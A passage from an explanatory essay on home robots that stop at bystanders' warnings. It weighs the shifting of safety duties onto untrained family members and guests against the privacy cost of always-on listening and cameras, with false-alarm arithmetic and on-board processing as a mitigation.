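The main objection is that manufacturers might rely on bystanders to prevent accidents. After someone is burned, a company could say that the robot would have stopped if anyone had shouted. This would be worst for the people least able to warn a robot, such as babies, people who cannot speak, and anyone who is asleep or in another room. Visitors would also be made responsible for safety without having agreed to it.

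Workplaces can assign such duties because employers train people. On a US building site, anyone who notices a danger must signal for the crane to stop, but the crane also has a trained operator. Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026) describes a new US standard on the responsibilities of companies that use mobile robots. Homes have no safety department to train family members or guests, and guests will not have read the robot's manual.

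ISO 10218 covers safe design, further measures to reduce risk, and information for users. In machine safety generally, engineers are supposed to take these in that order and rely on users' behaviour only for the risk that remains. A reasonable test for a home robot is therefore whether it would be safe enough to sell even if nobody ever warned it.

A record of warnings could also make manufacturers more accountable. If 300 families had shouted at their robots for the same behaviour, the company could hardly claim that the next accident was unforeseeable. But the company would have to collect information from inside people's homes to keep such a record.

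### The cost in privacy

A robot that responds to gasps and glances has to listen to and watch everyone nearby, including guests. How much it stores depends heavily on how often it raises false alarms. Over 60 hours of use, a detector would check 108,000 two-second windows. If it raises a false alarm in 2% of them, and the robot saves ten seconds around each one, the robot records six hours of family life for a single unsafe event. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it would record 18 minutes.

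The recordings would also be skewed, because a detector triggered by raised voices, cries and frightened faces would tend to save arguments, tantrums and bad news.

*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concerned physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. It also found that trust and data protection affect how safe people consider a robot. A family that feels watched may cover the robot's camera, and the robot would then miss their gestures and perhaps obstacles.

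The robot can avoid some of this loss of privacy by processing sound and images on board and deleting them within seconds unless it detects a warning. It can also limit listening to when it is moving or holding something, which would cut listening time by more than 90% for a robot that works two hours a day. Finally, it can store measurements of faces and voices instead of recordings, as the organisers of one error-detection competition did when they shared their data. But if the robot started refusing to enter the kitchen, an adult could not learn much about why from a list of measurements, and might need the recording to find and correct a false lesson.

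A stop button works without a microphone or camera, and a simple distance sensor can protect a guest without identifying them or recording their speech.
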